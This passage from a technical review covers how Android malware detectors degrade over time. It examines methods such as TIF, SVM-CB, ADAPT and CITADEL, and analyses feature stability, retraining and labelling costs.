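| Service name from a small family | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | Yes | No |

The permission is invariant. The large family's name is discriminative over the two years together, since 25% of the malware has it, but it isn't stable, because its ratio in each year is 20 points away from that average. The small family's name fails only the test of discrimination. It counts as stable even though it vanished completely, because a ratio that starts near zero can't fall far.

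Rare names matter because together they can cover much of the malware. If a hundred small families each had their own name in 0.5% of the malware, those names would cover half of it. A detector could rely on the names to catch all of these apps, then miss them all once the names changed, even though no single name would count as unstable.

### What ordinary training picks up

Zheng and colleagues used 110,723 benign and 20,790 malicious AndroZoo apps from 2014 to 2021 to test whether detectors learn invariant features. They trained DeepDREBIN, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, on the 2014 apps and divided the rest into 30 test periods. They tracked the ten features that best separated malicious from benign apps in the training data, and the ten that were most important to the network on the test apps, as measured by integrated gradients.

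The ten most discriminative training features remained good at separating malware from benign apps. They included `Runtime.exec`, which runs a system command, and the permission `GET_TASKS`, both rare in benign apps. The network's F1 still fell, and it relied most on features that varied in how well they separated the classes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the training data contains stable, discriminative features, but ordinary training leads the model to rely on unstable ones.

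The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Ten stable features may not be enough to recognise most malware, so the network may have needed others. Training the same network on only the stable features would test this. Also, `getSystemService`, one of the paper's examples of behaviour shared by malware families, is a poor sign of malware. It occurs in the adware families Airpush and Hiddad, but nearly all benign apps in Daoudi and colleagues' later datasets had it too.

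### How TIF trains a detector

TIF groups the training apps into monthly "environments" according to when VirusTotal first received them. The detector has an encoder, which turns an app's features into a shorter list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns that list into a score. TIF adds two terms to the usual penalty for errors.

The contrastive term shapes the encoder's output so that apps of the same class end up close together. Malware consists of many families, so pulling all of it towards one point would lose useful differences, while handling each family separately would leave little data for the small ones. TIF therefore gives each class several reference points, called proxies. Training pulls each app towards the proxies it most resembles and pushes malicious proxies away from benign ones. After each batch of apps, the proxies move too:

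P′ = γP + (1 − γ)WᵀX

Here P holds the proxies' positions, X the encoded apps, and W the weights that assign apps to proxies. The constant γ sets how slowly the proxies move.

The gradient penalty comes from a general method called invariant risk minimisation. Imagine multiplying all the scores by a number s. If R_e is the average loss in month e and there are m months, the penalty is

1/m × Σ (dR_e/ds at s = 1)²

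It is zero if making the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any month. For a group of apps that all have the score f, of which a share p are malicious, the derivative under logistic loss is

f × (σ(f) − p), where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

Suppose a service name gives apps a score of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of malware. If 95% of the apps with this name are malicious in January and 60% in June, the derivatives are −0.14 and +0.56. The score is too low for January and too high for June. No single score fits both months, but the model can reduce the penalty by giving the name less weight. A permission that indicates malware 88% of the time in both months adds almost nothing to the penalty.

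The formula also makes the penalty weak for rare names. Each derivative is an average over all the month's apps, so a name found in one app in a thousand contributes a thousandth as much as one found in every app, and squaring makes its contribution smaller still. Overconfidence about one feature can also cancel underconfidence about another. Like SVM-CB, the SVM that limits the weights of features in decline, TIF cannot account for names that disappear only after the training period.

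TIF trains in two stages. It first applies the contrastive term within each month, so that the encoder learns whatever is useful in that month. It then applies the term to all months together and adds the gradient penalty. A training pass through the data takes about three times as long as with the ordinary network, but classifying an app takes no longer.

### Results from 2015 to 2025

Zheng and colleagues trained all the models on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month until June 2025. The table gives AUT, the average F1 over time. In this comparison, APIGraph, which groups API calls with similar meanings, and TIF both use DeepDREBIN's network.

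| Test year | DREBIN | SVM-CB | DeepDREBIN | With APIGraph | With TIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.928 |
| 2016 | 0.811 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.877 |
| 2017 | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.794 |
| 2019 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.769 |
| 2020 | 0.665 | 0.723 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.732 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.717 |
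| 2022 | 0.616 | 0.687 | 0.661 | 0.658 | 0.688 |
| 2023 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.638 | 0.635 | 0.665 |
| 2024 | 0.601 | 0.645 | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.654 |

TIF scored highest in every year, but its lead over DeepDREBIN shrank from 0.069 in 2015 to about 0.03 in 2020 and later. APIGraph made almost no difference. SVM-CB, a linear model, scored below plain DREBIN until 2018 and above it from 2019, as one would expect from a method that trades early performance for a slower decline. In 2021 and 2022 it was within 0.001 of TIF.

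Malware makes up 30% of the 2015 test apps but only 10% to 15% in each year from 2016 to 2024, which raises every detector's F1 for 2015 and makes that year look easier than the others. Zheng and colleagues describe the scores as annual, but they fall more smoothly than yearly results usually do and look like running averages since January 2015. If they are, every later row includes TIF's early lead, and the score for 2020 alone would be about 0.55 with TIF and 0.64 without it.

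Much of the improvement comes from the contrastive term. Adding only the first stage raised AUT for 2015 from 0.859 to 0.902, well over half of the total gain. Adding the gradient penalty as well left 2015 almost unchanged at 0.900 but helped in every later year. From 2020 to 2022, this version, which lacks the second round of contrastive training, scored slightly above full TIF. Using quarters instead of months as environments lowered AUT for 2015 to 0.915 but raised it from 2019 on, including from 0.717 to 0.750 in 2021. Ordinary regularisation helped much less. Its best score for 2015 was 0.869, achieved by penalising large weights.

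TIF helped less with new families. It raised AUT by 5.8% on average when the later malware came from families in the training data, but by only 3.2% when the test included new families. If new families cause much of the decline, as they did in the one dataset where researchers have traced the decline family by family, they limit what any method that learns only from old malware can achieve.

### Whether TIF reduces reliance on identifiers

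TIF improved detectors that don't use component names or web addresses. For 2015, it raised MalScan's score from 0.842 to 0.902 and BERTroid's from 0.771 to 0.833. MalScan uses sensitive API calls, and BERTroid uses only permissions. These gains are nearly as large as DeepDREBIN's, so most of TIF's benefit probably doesn't come from giving these identifiers less weight.

The most important features support the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues list each model's top ten for Airpush apps from the training period, later Airpush apps, and apps from Hiddad, a family absent from the training data. Web addresses and component names make up 15 of TIF's 30 entries and 11 of DeepDREBIN's. TIF's 15 include `revmob.com`, an advertising network's address, and `com.google.android.gms.ads.AdActivity`, from Google's advertising kit. Most of the 15 belong to shared services, which may be why they last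 longer than a name from a single app.

Zheng and colleagues emphasise other entries on TIF's lists, such as the intents `USER_PRESENT` and `PACKAGE_ADDED`, which let adware start when the user becomes active or installs an app. They argue that these reflect what adware needs to do, whereas the ordinary network favours particular API calls that a later version can replace. Yet Angioni and colleagues, who also trained on apps from 2014, found that the same two intents were among the features that most harmed a linear detector, because their use in malware was falling quickly. The two methods therefore disagree on which features are stable, since SVM-CB limits the weights of these intents while TIF ranks them highly.

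### Filtering out what a model learns quickly

Yang, Yuan, Lou and Qin published another training method, SCRR, in 2024. According to Zheng and colleagues, it disentangles features during training to reduce spurious correlations, on the premise that models learn such correlations faster than lasting patterns. Zheng and colleagues object that SCRR may discard informative combinations, such as an API call and an intent that together indicate malicious behaviour, and that it depends on a particular set of features. They didn't include SCRR in their experiments, so they don't compare it directly with TIF.

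Learning speed can't by itself distinguish a name from a permission. If a linear model starts with all weights at zero and the classes are the same size, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to

share of malware with the feature − share of benign apps with it

A model learns a service name found in 30% of malware and no benign apps exactly as fast as it learns a permission found in 50% of malware and 20% of benign apps. A filter that removed whatever the model learned first would remove both. It would also miss names from small malware families, which the model learns slowly.

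### Retraining lets a detector use short-lived names

A frequently retrained detector can use a feature while it works and drop it when it stops being useful. Retraining also adds new malware families to the training data, which changing the training objective cannot do. In Tegegn and Rubin's tests, using training data one year newer more than doubled recall on the malware from 2017.

Retraining doesn't remove the dependence on names. DREBIN scored well in Daoudi and colleagues' study after training on apps from the same years as the test apps, but it still missed an app with one renamed activity. Retraining can shorten the time that a new name helps an app evade detection, if someone identifies the renamed app as malware.

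TIF can reduce how often a detector needs updating. Zheng and colleagues compared it with HCC, the neural network that also learns from family labels, on apps from 2015 to 2021. They updated each detector with 100 newly labelled apps whenever its F1 fell below 0.90. HCC needed 65 updates and TIF 38, a saving of 2,700 labels. In practice nobody could use this rule, because calculating F1 requires the labels that the rule is meant to save.

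### How many labels an update needs

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) measured how much labelling retraining requires. It used the same Android competition data as the earlier study by Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, which tested removing names, and retrained detectors after each of ten quarters from 2020 to mid-2022. Each quarter had about 13,750 apps. Choosing which apps to label is called active learning. The table shows average recall for a linear SVM at a false-positive rate of 1%.

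| Share of new apps labelled | Random choice | Least certain predictions | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.9% | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 74.5% | 78.6% | 80.2% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 83.5% |

Without retraining, recall was 74.9%. Retraining with every app labelled raised it to 82.2%. BADGE, which selects apps that would change the model a lot and differ from one another, achieved about half of that gain with 1% of the labels, or roughly 140 apps a quarter. With 10%, it did slightly better than full labelling. Retraining on a random 1% was worse than not retraining. With a random forest, recall was 80.6% with the 10% of labels selected by BADGE and 83.1% with all of them.

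The detectors used a fixed list of the 10,000 most frequent features, so these gains came from new weights, not new names. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a retrained detector hardly needs a new vocabulary. Because the list leaves out rare, short-lived names, the study can't show how much retraining would gain from them.

On Windows files, retraining mattered much more. Recall was 56.6% without retraining, 86.7% with all the labels, and 84.8% with BADGE and a tenth of the labels. Part of that gap may come from the dataset, which joins two releases collected in different ways.

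### A score for stability

Minnei and colleagues also propose a stability score that doesn't depend on the detector. For each feature, a statistical test determines whether it is associated with malware (+1), with benign apps (−1), or with neither (0), first in the training data and then in the next batch. If a_j and b_j are the two results for feature j, and there are d features, the score is

β = 1/d × Σ (a_j × b_j − u_j)

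where u_j is 1 if exactly one of the two results is zero, and 0 otherwise. A feature adds 1 if it keeps its association and subtracts 1 if the association reverses, appears or disappears. If six of ten features keep their association, one reverses, one loses it and two never had any, β is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

This differs from stability in TIF's sense. A service name that falls from 45% to 5% of malware and never occurs in benign apps is unstable by TIF's definition, but it is still associated with malware and so adds 1 to β, even though a detector that relied on it would lose a lot of recall. Names too rare for the test to detect an association count as 0, even if they disappear. Batch size also matters, because a weak association may be significant in a large training set but not in a smaller set of new apps.

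Higher stability (β) went with higher F1, with a correlation of 0.579 on the Android data and 0.721 on the Windows data. β therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in F1 on Android and about half on Windows. The researchers pooled results from several retraining strategies tested on the same periods, so the data points aren't independent. Recent training data could also raise both β and F1 without one causing the other. Because calculating β requires labels for the new apps, it can help explain a decline in F1 but can't be used to predict one before the labels arrive.

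### Training on a detector's own predictions

If labels are scarce, a detector can treat its own confident predictions as labels (pseudo-labels) and retrain on them. For example, a malicious app may contain a known API call and a new service name. If the call is enough for a confident detection, retraining on the app can teach the detector to associate the name with malware, which helps it catch a later version without the call. But if the detector wrongly flags a harmless app, it learns to associate a harmless name with malware, and repeated updates can reinforce the mistake.

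Minnei and colleagues found that retraining on pseudo-labels alone was worse overall than not retraining. The SVM's recall fell from 74.9% without retraining to between 65.3% and 73.9%, depending on the method and the number of pseudo-labels. Adding pseudo-labels to real ones helped mainly when real labels covered less than 2% of the new apps.

Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, got better results by treating the two classes differently. Detectors usually become less confident about malware than about benign apps as time passes, so a single cut-off for confidence would select too few malicious apps. ADAPT has a cut-off τ for each class and adjusts it every month:

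τ′ = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

where μ is the average confidence of that month's predictions for the class and λ sets the speed of adjustment. ADAPT also trains on altered and blended copies of apps, which should make the model less sure of its mistakes. The table shows results with XGBoost and DREBIN features for July 2020 to December 2021, after the researchers removed duplicate apps.

| Updates | F1 | Recall | Benign apps wrongly flagged |
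|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 34.4% | 0.66% |
| ADAPT, with pseudo-labels | 57.1% | 43.4% | 0.24% |
| True labels | 68.3% | 58.8% | 0.52% |

ADAPT closed about half of the gap in F1 but only 37% of the gap in recall. It also needed six months of later labelled apps, which Alam and colleagues used to choose its settings. The test contains only 822 malicious apps, about 46 a month. On API Graph, ADAPT raised XGBoost's F1 from 66.5% to 73.2%, but it also raised the share of benign apps wrongly flagged from 0.97% to 2.26%.

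### A few labels every month

*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) combines pseudo-labels with a small number of real labels each month. It also randomly switches some features on or off in the unlabelled apps and trains the detector to classify the altered apps as it did the originals, so that it depends less on any single feature. This switching crudely imitates how malware changes. With *LAMDA*'s 4,561 features and a 5% chance of switching each one, an app that has 80 of them would lose about four and gain about 224.

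CITADEL chooses which apps to label by adding three signals: a small difference between the probabilities of the two classes, low confidence, and distance from any labelled app. With only two classes, the difference equals twice the confidence minus 1, so the first two signals measure the same thing and uncertainty in effect counts double.

The table shows F1 on four datasets. Chen-AZ covers 2019 to 2021. The MaMaDroid dataset consists of apps from *LAMDA*, described by sequences of API calls.

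| Labels per month | LAMDA | MaMaDroid | Chen-AZ | API Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 30.9% | 26.2% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| 50 | 70.9% | 30.9% | 72.7% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 73.8% | 37.6% | 75.7% | 91.9% |
| 200 | 75.4% | 40.8% | 76.1% | 92.6% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 44.9% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

On *LAMDA*, 50 labels a month raised recall from 25.2% to 66.4% and slightly reduced false alarms. That comes to fewer than 6,000 labels over about ten years of testing. On three of the four datasets, the first 50 labels improved results more than the next 350 did.

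DREBIN-style features gained far more from updates than API call sequences did. With 200 labels a month, CITADEL caught 73.5% of malware and wrongly flagged 2.8% of benign apps on *LAMDA*, which uses DREBIN-style features. On the MaMaDroid data, which use API call sequences, it caught 62.4% and wrongly flagged 20.4%. These results fit the idea that names and addresses remain useful if the detector is kept up to date, but they don't prove it, because the MaMaDroid data contain far fewer apps and *LAMDA*'s vocabulary draws on apps from the test years.

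HCC's F1 on *LAMDA* was only 37.4% with 50 labels a month. But HCC reportedly flagged 93.7% of benign apps as malware, which suggests a setup problem, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much better CITADEL is.

### The cost of labels and the gap between updates

A malware analyst can review about 80 samples a day, according to figures that Haque and colleagues cite, while more than 300,000 new malicious Android samples appear each month. Reviewing one month's samples would take one analyst 3,750 working days. CITADEL's 50 labels would take less than one day, and its 400 labels would take five. A budget set as a percentage is harder to meet, because even 1% of the new malware would be 3,000 samples a month, which would take one analyst more than 37 days.

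Antivirus verdicts cost much less, but security companies may need weeks to agree on a new variant. Retraining experiments generally skip this wait and give the detector its labels as soon as each month or quarter ends. *ActDroid* tested late labels and showed that the delay can matter.

Delays are a particular problem for names. Suppose a malware author uses a service name for six months, and labels arrive two months after the end of the month in which an app appears. A detector retrained monthly can learn the name from the first month's apps at the end of the third month, and use it for the remaining three. With yearly retraining, the detector might not learn the name until after the author had stopped using it. A permission that the malware needs would still be useful then.
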